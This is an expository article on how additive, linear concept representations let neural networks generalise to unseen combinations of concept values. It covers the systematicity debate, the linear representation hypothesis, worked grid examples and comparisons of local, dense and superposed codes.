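# Linear concept representations and compositional generalisation in neural networks

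## What compositional generalisation and linear representation mean

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a neural network trained on red circles, red squares and blue squares generalises compositionally if it also correctly identifies the colour and shape of a blue circle. Training on every combination is rarely possible, so most systems that work outside the laboratory depend on this ability to some degree.

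One explanation of compositional generalisation is geometric. A network turns each input into a vector (a list of numbers). If colour and shape each make a fixed contribution to that vector, and these contributions add, then the vector for a blue circle falls in a region where the later stages of the network already give correct answers. This explanation is closely related to the linear representation hypothesis, a popular and loosely worded idea about how networks store information. The two are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

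### The grid and its missing cells

A *concept* here means a property that varies across inputs, such as colour, and a *concept value* is one setting of it, such as red. A *combination* picks one value for every concept. With two concepts the combinations form a grid, and an experimenter can leave some cells out of training:

| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | training | training | training |
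| **blue** | held out | training | training |
| **green** | training | training | held out |

Training includes blue shapes, green shapes, circles and triangles, but never a blue circle or a green triangle, so these two are *unseen combinations*. A purple star would pose a different problem, because neither purple nor star is a value in the grid.

With $k$ concepts of $n$ values each, there are $n^k$ combinations. Six concepts with ten values each give a million combinations from only sixty concept values. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, point out that if each concept value contributes a vector and these vectors add, $n \cdot k$ vectors are enough to represent all $n^k$ combinations. In this example, sixty vectors would represent all million. They also acknowledge that a list of concept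 values leaves out which value belongs to which object, so a red circle beside a blue square gets the same list as a blue circle beside a red square.

An input's *embedding* is the vector of activations that a network uses to represent it. A *readout* is a function that turns an embedding into a prediction. Readouts are usually linear, meaning that they score each concept value by taking a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates and adding a constant, then predict the value with the highest score. A *linear probe* is a linear readout that a researcher trains on a network whose weights are frozen. The restriction to linear readouts matters because, as Uselis and colleagues note, a powerful enough readout could memorise the right answer for any set of distinct embeddings, so its success would be weak evidence about the network. A concept is *decodable* if some linear readout recovers it.

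This research often uses two families of image models, CLIP and DINO. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so the embedding of "a photo of a cat" can serve directly as the readout weights for cats. DINO is an image encoder trained without captions or labels, so researchers attach a linear probe to it.

The held-out-combination test trains on some cells and measures accuracy on others. Some experimenters train on a random 70% of the grid, others on just enough cells to cover every value. In their main experiments, Uselis and colleagues train probes on 10% of the combinations and test on a separate 10%. On dSprites, a set of synthetic images with six concepts (shape, orientation, size, colour, horizontal position and vertical position), they train one classifier per concept and average the six accuracies. A model that always gets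 five concepts right and the sixth wrong would score 83% on this average without ever getting a whole combination right.

It also matters which part of the system was trained without the held-out cells. In a small network trained from scratch, the whole network was. With a pretrained CLIP or DINO model, only the probe was, and the encoder's own large training set may well have contained blue circles. The test then measures whether the arrangement of the embeddings lets a readout transfer, which is a narrower question than whether the encoder can handle combinations that are new to it.

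### An old dispute about recombination

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argued that neural networks, then called connectionist models, could not be the right theory of thought. Its evidence was that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property it called systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising a giant phrase book could easily understand one sentence and not the other. Real speakers don't have such gaps, so the paper argued that sentences must consist of reusable parts in a structure, and by a parallel argument that thoughts must too. A symbolic system has such parts by construction, but a network need not have them. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could at best describe how a brain implements a symbolic system.

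Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of systematicity, which good behaviour alone does not provide. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) illustrate this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* with a language of four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A lookup table with four entries handles the language perfectly but does not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never just three. The geometric account does somewhat better, because it uses the same vector for blue in every blue cell, but it still does not explain why training should produce such vectors. Plain addition also fails on the original example, because the sum of the vectors for John, loves and the girl is the same whoever loves whom.

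Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the dispute experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their benchmark, SCAN, consists of 20,910 commands such as "jump around left twice", each with one correct sequence of actions. They trained recurrent networks, then the standard models for sequences, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. When they held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of them right. In another test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but included the full range of composed commands for other verbs such as "walk" and "run". The best network then got only 1.2% of the composed "jump" commands right. When they did the same with "turn left", the best network got 90.3% right, apparently because the turning action also appears in the correct output for many other commands.

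Lake and Baroni compared the network's embeddings of commands by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but no training command scored above 0.15 with "jump". This suggests that the network represented "jump" too differently from the other verbs to apply what it had learned about "twice" and "around left" to it. Accuracy rose with more varied examples. With 8 composed "jump" commands in training, accuracy on the rest was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%.

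These figures are out of date as a measure of what networks can do. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% on a compositional split of SCAN with an ordinary prompt and 99.7% with newer prompting methods. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced one of those methods, in which the model first breaks a long command into short ones. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) still finds a gap between networks and people, but a smaller one than ever before. The explanatory dispute is less settled. Lake and Baroni proposed in 2023 that practice on many small artificial languages makes a network systematic, but Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the resulting model struggles with rules even slightly outside its training distribution and makes unsystematic errors inside it.

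### Three claims under one name

The geometric idea has roots in work on word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that subtracting a language model's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". In terms of the grid, the concepts are gender and royalty, and the vectors for three cells predict the fourth. The early results were weaker than they looked. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

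Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if features (roughly, concept values) correspond to directions in activation space, and if an input's embedding is the sum of the directions present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is active. "Linear representation" can refer to at least three claims: that a concept is decodable, that it varies along a single direction, or that the contributions of different concepts add.

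The geometric account needs addition. Call the contribution that a concept value makes to an embedding its *concept vector*, and write it $u$. A representation is *additive* if every combination's embedding is the sum of its concept vectors, up to a constant $b$:

$$z(\text{blue}, \text{circle}) = b + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{circle}}$$

Whatever this sum leaves out is the *interaction term*.

A made-up example shows why decodability is too weak. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding puts red squares at (0, 0), blue squares at (1, 0) and red circles at (0, 1). A natural readout for these three training cells labels a point blue if its first coordinate is above 0.5 and a circle if its second coordinate is above 0.5. Additivity would put blue circles at (1, 1), where this readout is correct. If the network instead puts them at (−3, −3), the readout labels them red squares. Both concepts are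 still decodable over all four cells, since one slanted line separates red from blue and another separates squares from circles. Decodability over the full grid therefore means that a good readout exists, but not that training on part of the grid will find it.

Variation along a single direction is a property of one concept at a time, and it neither implies additivity nor follows from it. If blue moves squares one step to the right and circles three steps to the right, colour has a single direction but the embedding still has an interaction term. An embedding can also be additive when a concept has no single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order on a circle, and the months on another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles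 to add days to a weekday or months to a month. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction carries the weekday. This is compatible with additivity, because the formula puts no condition on how the vectors of one concept lie relative to each other. The seven weekday vectors can form a circle or any other curve, provided that each vector stays the same whatever values the other concepts take.

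Engels and colleagues therefore dispute only the claim that each feature is a single direction, and still treat a representation as a sum of features. In response to their work, Chris Olah of Anthropic, the laboratory behind the 2022 definition, concedes in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had combined two claims, and he regards mathematical linearity as much the deeper one. His version of linearity requires both addition and scaling, meaning that a stronger feature gives a longer vector, though a grid of discrete values needs only addition.

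Additivity does not guarantee linear decodability either. In a one-dimensional embedding where blue adds 1, square adds 2, and red and circle add nothing, the red circle, blue circle, red square and blue square sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The colours alternate, so no single threshold separates them, although a nonlinear readout could. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives general bounds for a layer that stores $m$ features as a sum, with at most $s$ active at once. Up to constants, $s \log(m/s)$ dimensions are enough for a nonlinear readout, while a linear readout needs at least $(s^2/\log s)\log(m/s)$. The geometric account therefore requires both additivity and enough dimensions for a linear readout to work on the training cells.

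### A family of hypotheses

Papers often don't specify which of these claims they mean. Lee and colleagues counted new papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 2 in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) explicitly formulates it as a sum of feature vectors. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on the right formulation. It adds that circles like those of the months can arise when a network compresses features that each have a single direction, so the circles are weaker evidence against single-direction features than they appear.

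The survey sorts the statements by strength. In the strong version, networks represent all their features as directions, and the weekday circles count against this. In the weak version, they represent some features as directions. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings.

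The choice of concept alone can determine whether a representation is judged linear. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. They therefore propose that every claim name its model, layer, feature and data, and say whether it concerns the presence of information or the network's use of it. This would be a real improvement, but it would not address the main problem for recombination, because their criterion for presence requires only that each feature be decodable on its own within a stated error tolerance. A network could meet that criterion for both colour and shape even if its representation included a large interaction term between them.

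Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask which changes to an embedding change only how it is described. The group action is the mathematical rule that specifies these changes. They distinguish formulations in terms of displacements, decoding, sums and subspaces, and show that these refer to different kinds of object. If someone doubles one axis of an embedding and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate, the network computes the same thing as before. But a displacement along that axis, such as the step from red to blue, doubles, while the matching weight in a linear probe halves. Probe weights and concept vectors are both lists of $d$ numbers, and researchers routinely compare them by angle, but the comparison depends on a choice of geometry that they seldom state.

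The stretching preserves additivity, since the stretched concept vectors still sum to the stretched embedding, but it can change right angles. For example, it turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not perpendicular. Some theories of compositional generalisation call for a stronger property, *cross-concept orthogonality*, in which changing one concept moves the embedding at right angles to changing another. Whether a network has this property can therefore depend on the coordinates as well as on the function it computes. This is less of a concern for CLIP, where angles have a definite role because it compares images with captions by the angle between their embeddings.

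## How adding concept vectors handles an unseen combination

Take two concepts, colour and shape, and let $z_{ij}$ be the embedding of colour $i$ with shape $j$. If many images show the same combination in different positions or on different backgrounds, $z_{ij}$ is their average. Any grid of embeddings fits the formula

$$z_{ij} = m + u_i + v_j + e_{ij}$$

where $m$ is a constant shared by the whole grid, $u_i$ is the concept vector of colour $i$, $v_j$ is the concept vector of shape $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the interaction term. The formula assumes nothing by itself, because $e_{ij}$ can absorb whatever the other terms miss. The substantive claim is that $e_{ij}$ is zero, or small enough to ignore.

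### The fourth corner

Let colour 1 be red and colour 2 blue, and let shape 1 be square and shape 2 circle. If the interaction terms are zero, the three familiar combinations determine the fourth:

$$z_{22} = z_{21} + z_{12} - z_{11}$$

Blue square plus red circle minus red square equals blue circle. When we substitute the formula for each term, the red and square vectors cancel, as does one copy of $m$, leaving $m + u_2 + v_2$. This works because the step from red to blue is the same for squares as for circles. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that embeddings are additive exactly when the difference between two combinations doesn't depend on the values they share.

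Economists use the same arithmetic, called difference-in-differences, to estimate what would have happened to one group without a policy, based on how another group changed. *Entry-Specific Matrix Estimation under Arbitrary Sampling Patterns* (Chen, Xi and Yu, 2024) derives it as a special case of a general method for filling in additive tables.

If the interaction terms are not zero, the prediction misses the true embedding by $e_{22} - e_{21} - e_{12} + e_{11}$.

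A linear readout inherits the rule. Suppose a colour readout gives each embedding a score $s$, positive for blue and negative for red. Under exact additivity,

$$s(\text{blue circle}) = s(\text{blue square}) + \big[s(\text{red circle}) - s(\text{red square})\big]$$

The bracketed term is the effect of shape on the colour score, measured on red objects. If the readout does not depend on shape, this term is zero and the blue circle gets the same score as the blue square. But if the term is negative and larger in magnitude than the blue square's score, the readout labels the blue circle red, even though it classifies all three training combinations correctly and the embeddings are perfectly additive. Additivity determines the new combination's embedding, but the predicted colour also depends on which readout training produces.

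### Recovering concept vectors by averaging

When embeddings for the whole grid are available, averaging recovers the concept vectors. With $n$ colours and $n$ shapes,

$$m = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} z_{ij}, \qquad u_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j z_{ij} - m, \qquad v_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{ij} - m$$

The vector for blue is the average of all blue embeddings minus $m$, the average of all embeddings. Each colour's row contains every shape once, so shape contributes the same amount to every row average, and subtracting $m$ removes it.

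The embeddings cannot determine an absolute vector for blue, because adding any vector $a$ to all the colour vectors and subtracting it from all the shape vectors leaves every embedding unchanged. Averaging makes the colour vectors sum to zero, and likewise the shape vectors, and Trager and colleagues prove that only one decomposition meets this condition. The vector for blue then describes how blue differs from the average colour in the grid, so adding a purple row would change it.

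Trager and colleagues show that even when additivity fails, averaging gives the closest additive approximation in total squared distance, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. One of their examples combines three colours with "bike" and "house". The vector for green then comes from "a green bike" and "a green house", and the second phrase may bring in some of the meaning of "greenhouse". Their method allows unequal weights, so a researcher can count the house phrases less.

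Plain averages are unreliable when cells are missing. If the grid lacks a blue circle, the red average covers a square and a circle but the blue average covers only a square, so the difference between them mixes colour with shape. Solving the equations for all the seen cells jointly avoids this problem, and the resulting vectors can predict embeddings that were not used in the fit. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) reports that sums of root and suffix vectors predict word embeddings fairly well for root–suffix pairs outside the fitting data.

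### A worked example in the plane

Suppose a network embeds three training combinations in two dimensions as follows:

| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| **blue** | (−1, 1) | held out |

Colour moves the embedding horizontally and shape moves it vertically. The *maximum-margin* colour readout is the line that separates red from blue while staying as far as possible from the nearest training point. The red and blue squares are 2 apart, so no separating line can be more than 1 away from both. The vertical line $x = 0$ is exactly 1 away from both squares and from the red circle, so it is the maximum-margin readout.

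By the fourth-corner rule, an additive network puts the blue circle at (−1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1). This point is on the blue side of the line, as far from it as the blue square is. The maximum-margin shape readout is the line $y = 0$, which correctly labels the point a circle.

Other lines fit the training data too. The line $y = x + 1$ has the blue square on one side and both red shapes on the other, but it puts (−1, −1) on the red side. The example therefore depends on training finding the wide-margin line. Uselis and colleagues (2026) rely on an earlier theorem for this step: when a linear readout can separate the classes, gradient descent on the standard logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction. Roughly, once every training point is on the correct side, each point's loss shrinks exponentially as its score grows. The points nearest the boundary then account for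 almost all of the remaining loss, so further training moves the boundary away from them. Even the maximum-margin readout can fail on the fourth corner if the colour and shape directions are not perpendicular.

If the blue circle is instead at (0.5, −1) and the other three points stay where they are, the training data are the same, so the readout is still $x = 0$ and labels the blue circle red. Colour is still linearly separable over all four points, since the line $x = 0.75$ has both blue shapes on its left and both red shapes on its right. Colour is therefore decodable in both versions of the example, but only the first is additive.

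Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) draw the same contrast in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, with an orange square as the missing combination. Adding orange squares to the training data fixes the readout, but this requires examples of the missing combination. Fixing every missing combination this way would mean collecting examples of all of them.

An interaction that is small by the usual measures can cause this failure. In the second version, averaging over all four points gives an interaction term of (0.375, 0) or (−0.375, 0) in each cell, and the additive part still accounts for 92% of the variance around the mean. The colour readout fails when the interaction moves the new point across the boundary. The blue circle could move up to 1 unit to the right of its predicted position before the readout failed, and any distance up or down without changing its colour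 label. Exact additivity is therefore sufficient for a correct colour label in this example, but not necessary.

### Noise around the four points

Real images of the same combination scatter around their average. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) place a round cloud of points, with variance 1 in each direction, at each corner of the same square. They find that an ordinary classifier trained without the cloud at (−1, −1) fails on it.

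The classifier makes this error because blue circles have probability zero in its training data. The only training points near (−1, −1), the centre of the missing blue-circle cloud, are outliers from the other three clouds. The red-circle and blue-square clouds contribute equally because they are equally close, and the more distant red-square cloud adds a few more red points. If the three clouds are equally common, a classifier that matched the training distribution perfectly would give red a probability of about 53% at (−1, −1), so it would wrongly choose red even though the averages are exactly additive.

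Mahajan and colleagues built a classifier that scores a combination of concepts by adding one score per concept value. At test time, it treats every combination as equally likely and applies a correction computed from the training data. They tested it on Waterbirds, which contains pictures of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds, after removing one of the four bird–background groups from training. Accuracy on the worst group averaged 78.7% with their method and 43.0% with ordinary training. An existing method, Logit Correction, reached 75.5%, so much of the gain doesn't require theirs. The advantage was clearer on CelebA, which contains celebrity faces labelled by hair colour and gender. Their method reached 81.8% there, compared with 67.8% for the best alternative in their main comparison.

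### Twenty cells out of a hundred

With addition, training can omit only one combination in a 2 × 2 grid, but it can omit more in larger grids. Proposition 4.1 of the 2025 paper by Uselis and colleagues covers two concepts with $n$ values each, assuming that the embeddings are exactly additive and that the concept vectors jointly span $2n - 1$ dimensions. Two training combinations per concept value are then enough to construct a linear readout that is correct on all $n(n-2)$ unseen combinations. With $n = 10$, training covers 20 of the 100 combinations and the readout is correct on the other 80.

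The proof uses the cells that pair colour 1 with shapes 1 and 2, colour 2 with shapes 2 and 3, and so on, up to colour $n$ with shapes $n$ and 1. The argument has three steps.

1. **Find the constant.** Every colour and every shape appears exactly twice. The centred concept vectors sum to zero, so they cancel in the average over the training cells, and what remains is $m$.
2. **Solve for the concept vectors.** Each training cell gives an equation $u_i + v_j = z_{ij} - m$, so there are $2n$ equations for $2n$ unknown vectors.
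3. **Build the readout.** Because of the assumption about dimensions, no difference between colours is also a combination of differences between shapes. A linear projection can therefore keep the colour part of an embedding and delete the shape part. Applied to any blue object, including one with an unseen shape, it returns the vector for blue.

The published result holds, but two details of its proof need correcting. The proof describes the $2n$ equations as independent, but one of them is redundant. The equations for colour $i$ with shape $i$ add up to the sum of all the concept vectors, and so do the remaining equations. The paper separately proves that the colour vectors sum to zero, which supplies the missing constraint. The proof also treats the colour and shape subspaces as perpendicular, which doesn't follow from its assumptions. An oblique projection also works, provided the subspaces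 share only the zero vector.

The assumption about dimensions is stronger than necessary. Trager and colleagues prove that additive embeddings of an $n \times n$ grid span at most $2n - 1$ dimensions, and the proposition requires this maximum, which is 19 when $n = 10$. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a concept has many values in a small subspace, as with the circle of weekdays, and they expect that it can be relaxed. The third step suggests how. After the projection, a readout can choose the nearest colour vector. This rule is linear because the squared distance from a point $p$ to $u_i$ is $|p|^2 - 2p \cdot u_i + |u_i|^2$, and the only term that isn't linear in $p$ is the same for every colour. The rule works whenever the colour vectors are distinct and the colour and shape subspaces don't overlap, so it also works for values arranged in a circle.

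A more serious limitation is that the readout comes from solving equations, and the proposition doesn't guarantee that ordinary training on the same 20 cells would find it. The proposition also assumes exact additivity, which holds only partly in pretrained image models.

Twenty cells is also one more than the minimum. The grid has $2n - 1$ free vectors (the constant, $n - 1$ colours and $n - 1$ shapes), so 19 cells can be enough when $n = 10$. Mahajan and colleagues give one full row and one full column as a simple choice. Every other cell then forms a square with three seen cells, and the fourth-corner rule fills it in. For $k$ concepts the minimum is $1 + k(n-1)$, or 55 cells for the earlier example of six concepts, ten values each and a million combinations. Random selection needs more cells, but by a bound in the same paper, about 1,900 of the million determine all the rest with at least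 90% probability.

### When the seen cells share no value

Seeing every value twice is not enough without the right arrangement. Consider this grid:

| | square | circle | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | seen | seen | | |
| **blue** | seen | seen | | |
| **green** | | | seen | seen |
| **yellow** | | | seen | seen |

Each value appears in two seen combinations, and the total of eight is the number the proposition requires when $n = 4$. But the red and blue cells share no colour or shape with the green and yellow cells, so additivity cannot determine the remaining combinations.

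We can add any vector $a$ to the concept vectors for red and blue, and subtract it from those for square and circle, without changing any seen embedding. Each seen embedding contains either both changes, which cancel, or neither. The predicted red triangle, however, moves by $a$. Because $a$ can be any vector, the eight seen embeddings are consistent with any predicted position for the red triangle. Centring the vectors doesn't help, because it only rules out shifts that affect all the colours equally, and this one moves red and blue relative to green and yellow.

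A trained network gives red triangles an embedding, but the training cells contain no information about how a readout should treat it. In training, every triangle and star is green or yellow, so a colour readout can distinguish red and blue from green and yellow by shape alone. A readout that uses this shortcut would classify a red triangle as green or yellow.

In general, additivity determines the whole grid if the training combinations form a connected graph. This graph has a dot for each colour and each shape, and a line between a colour and a shape whenever their combination is in the training data. It is connected if you can get from any dot to any other along the lines. Statisticians have long called this a connected design, and *Empirical Bayes Estimates for a 2-Way Cross-Classified Additive Model* (2016) relies on it to estimate the averages of empty cells. The cells in the proof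 of Proposition 4.1 form a single ring, which is connected.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) contains a proof written for leaderboards that test AI models with different supporting software. Suppose two sets of concept vectors reproduce the same seen embeddings. In each seen cell, any difference between the two colour vectors must cancel the difference between the two shape vectors. Applying this along a path from cell to cell shows that all the colour vectors differ by one common vector and all the shape vectors differ by its negative. Centring removes these differences, so the two sets are identical.

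If the graph splits into pieces, addition can fill in only the combinations within each piece. Mahajan and colleagues prove that this limit is sharp for their additive classifiers, because some models match every training group perfectly and are still wrong outside the pieces. In the grid above, one extra cell, such as the red triangle, would join the two pieces and determine the remaining seven combinations.

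A connected graph also gives a formula for each unseen cell. *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (2021) writes it as an alternating sum along a path (the first seen cell minus the second, plus the third, and so on). The intermediate concept vectors cancel, leaving only those for the colour and shape at the two ends. The fourth-corner rule is this formula for a path of three cells.

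Longer paths are less reliable because each cell adds error. For noisy additive tables, Chen and colleagues show that the best achievable squared error for an entry is proportional to the electrical resistance between its row and its column, if each line in the graph is a one-ohm resistor. In the ring of 20 cells, the most distant combinations are nine steps apart one way and eleven the other, which gives a resistance of 4.95. With one full row and one full column, every unseen combination has a resistance of 3. That arrangement uses one fewer cell than the ring but is more accurate for over 60 of the 80 combinations that the ring leaves unseen. Interaction terms can also accumulate along a path, so a nearly additive embedding may support a good prediction across three cells but a poor one across nine.

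## Local, entangled and overlapping codes compared

A network could represent a grid of combinations by adding concept vectors, by giving each combination its own unit, or by giving each an arbitrary pattern over a few units. All three codes can tell the combinations apart and work for those seen in training, but they differ greatly in how much they help with unseen ones.

### Four codes for coloured shapes

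In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to illustrate the range from "local" codes, where one unit represents one thing, to "distributed" codes, where a pattern over many units represents it. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) reworks the example and argues that this range mixes up two different strategies. Spratling had already called the distinction a poor taxonomy in *Local versus distributed* (2005).

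With four colours and four shapes there are 16 combinations, and in Thorpe's example every unit is either on or off.

- The **local code** has 16 units, one per combination. It is a *conjunctive code*, meaning that each whole combination gets its own unit or an unrelated vector.
- The **compositional code** has 8 units, one for each colour and one for each shape. A red square switches on the red unit and the square unit.
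- The **dense code** has 4 units. These have 16 on–off patterns between them, and the code assigns one to each combination arbitrarily.
- The **mixed code** keeps colour and shape apart but gives each value a pattern over several units. In Olah's example, A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square.

Six units are enough for a mixed code. Three of the colours can each use one of the pairs AB, AC and BC, and the fourth can use A, B and C together. The shapes can use D, E and F in the same way.

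Say that a linear readout *selects* a set of combinations if its score is positive for exactly those combinations. There are 65,536 possible sets, and the number that a readout can select depends on the code:

| Code | Units | What red square and red circle share | Sets a linear readout can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| local | 16 | nothing | 65,536 |
| compositional | 8 | the red unit | 6,902 |
| mixed | 6 | the pattern for red | 6,902 |
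| dense | 4 | depends on the arbitrary assignment | 1,882 |

The local code is the most flexible. Olah points out that a readout from it can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. No linear readout from an additive code can do this. By the fourth-corner rule, the scores for the first pair have the same total as the scores for the second, so if both scores in the first pair are positive, at least one in the second must be too. The 6,902 sets that a linear readout from an additive code can pick out include the ones people usually want, such as everything red, red squares alone, or everything that is red or square.

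Most of the dense code's 1,882 sets have no such meaning. A linear readout can select the four red combinations in only about 5% of random assignments of the patterns. The dense code also has no natural place for intermediate objects, such as Olah's example of a purple square with rounded corners.

Four units are enough to avoid this problem if two encode colour and the other two encode shape. The four colours are then the corners of a square, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other three, so a linear readout can select any single colour. This code is additive. It uses all 16 patterns, as the dense code does, and differs only in assigning them according to colour and shape.

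### Why separate units give no transfer

When gradient descent trains a linear readout on an example, it changes the readout's weights by a multiple of that example's embedding. The score of any other combination therefore changes in proportion to the dot product of the two embeddings. (The readout's constant also changes, but this shifts all scores equally.)

In the local code, the embeddings of red square and red circle have a dot product of zero, so training the readout on one gives it no specific information about the other, even though both are red. In the compositional code, the dot product of red square with itself is 2 and with red circle is 1, so training on a red square moves the red circle's score half as far as the red square's. It also changes the weight on the square unit, which doesn't help the readout recognise red, but training on blue squares pushes that weight back. In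 the dense code, transfer depends on which combinations happen to share active units. For example, a red square could share three units with a green star and none with a red circle.

In the earlier example, the training set contains red squares, blue squares and red circles. In the local code, the blue-circle unit is never on during training, so its weight stays at its starting value. If that value is zero, the colour score for a blue circle is just the readout's constant. With one example of each training combination, the maximum-margin readout has a constant that favours red, because two of the three examples are red, so it labels the blue circle red.

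A linear probe trained on all 16 combinations would still identify red perfectly in the local code, by giving a positive weight to each of the four red units. Olah argues that it would be wrong to conclude from this that the code has a "red" feature. An additive fit can mislead in a similar way, because the additive part of the local code accounts for 40% of the variance around the mean with four colours and four shapes, and for two thirds in a 2 × 2 grid. A code can therefore have a moderately good additive fit on a small grid and still allow no transfer at all.

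The local code has advantages when recombination isn't the goal. In a local code, a red circle beside a blue square switches on two units, and no other pair of objects switches on the same two. The compositional code, like the lists of concept values described earlier, doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* adds that local codes are more efficient for detecting features in noisy data, while distributed codes are more versatile. The main disadvantage of a local code is its size. In the earlier six-concept example, it needs a million units, while a compositional code needs sixty.

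### The trade-off between composition and superposition

*Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. Olah regards superposition and composition as competing uses of the same space. With $m$ on–off units, there are $2^m$ possible patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so at most $m$ features fit. If only one feature is present at a time, up to $2^m$ fit, though recovering them generally takes a nonlinear readout.

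Codes can fall anywhere in a large range between these extremes. Twenty units have about a million patterns, which is enough for 20 features that combine freely, 1,448 features if exactly two are present at a time, or about a million features if only one is present at a time. These limits come from counting patterns alone. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's bounds, described earlier, show that linear readouts need more units.

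The mixed code works, even though its colour patterns overlap, because each object has only one colour. But suppose green is AB and red is AC. A scene containing both turns on units A, B and C, which is the pattern for the fourth colour.

The word "superposition" has a second meaning in this literature. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) use Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition, in which a representation is superpositional if the vector for "A and B" is the sum of the vectors for A and B. This doesn't require more features than dimensions. They report that an image model's embedding of a picture with an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its embeddings of two pictures with one object each. The same effect appeared in ten further examples, but not when they added raw pixels instead of embeddings.

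### Interference between overlapping directions

Suppose a network represents "striped" by the vector (1, 0) and "shiny" by (0.2, 0.98). Both have length 1, to within rounding, and their dot product is 0.2. A simple readout scores each feature by taking the dot product of the embedding with that feature's vector:

| Object | Embedding | Striped score | Shiny score |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 |
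| shiny only | (0.2, 0.98) | 0.2 | 1 |
| both | (1.2, 0.98) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The 0.2 is *interference*, so a striped object gets a small score for shininess even if it isn't shiny. When only one feature is present, subtracting 0.2 from each score and replacing negative results with zero removes the interference. The present feature then scores 0.8 and the absent one scores 0. If both features are present, each scores 1 after the subtraction.

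This filter fails if too many features are present. If an object has ten other features that each overlap with "shiny" by 0.2, its shiny score is 2 even though it isn't shiny. A threshold high enough to reject this object would also reject objects that are shiny.

A better linear readout avoids the problem when there are only two features in two dimensions. The weights (1, −0.204) give 1 for a striped object and 0 for a shiny one. If a third feature is added in the same plane, its vector is a weighted sum of the first two, so an object with only that feature has the same embedding as some mixture of striped and shiny. No linear readout can then recover all three features in every mixture, though a nonlinear one can if few are present at once.

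Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress features and then reconstruct them. With five features, two dimensions and features that were often present together, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three. When they made the features rarer, it began to store more than two. As features became rarer in a larger version with 20 features and about 5 dimensions, the network first stored the extra features in opposite pairs, where one feature's vector is the negative of the other's. Superposition occurred only when the output stage replaced negative values with zero, and a purely linear network never used it, however rare the features were.

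Interference can occur without an interaction term. In the table above, the embedding of an object with both features is exactly the sum of the two vectors, and the error arises in the readout. Interference can still matter for unseen combinations, because a shape vector that overlaps with a colour readout's direction changes the colour score, as described earlier. A readout with a wide margin can tolerate a few such overlaps, but an unseen combination may bring together several that push the score the same way. Cross-concept orthogonality removes these overlaps but limits how many concepts fit into a given number of dimensions.

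### Fractured and entangled representations

In superposition, each feature still has its own single direction. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe a less orderly possibility, the *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network uses separate mechanisms for the same concept in different contexts. It is entangled if mechanisms for unrelated concepts interfere, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the foliage in the background. They hypothesise that training a network on a fixed objective tends to produce both.

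If the colour concept were fractured, the step from red to blue in the grid would differ for each shape, which is an interaction term. The local code is an extreme case because it splits red across four unrelated units. The match is only approximate because Kumar and colleagues consider a network's whole circuitry, not just its embeddings, and a network could reach an additive embedding through redundant and untidy calculations.

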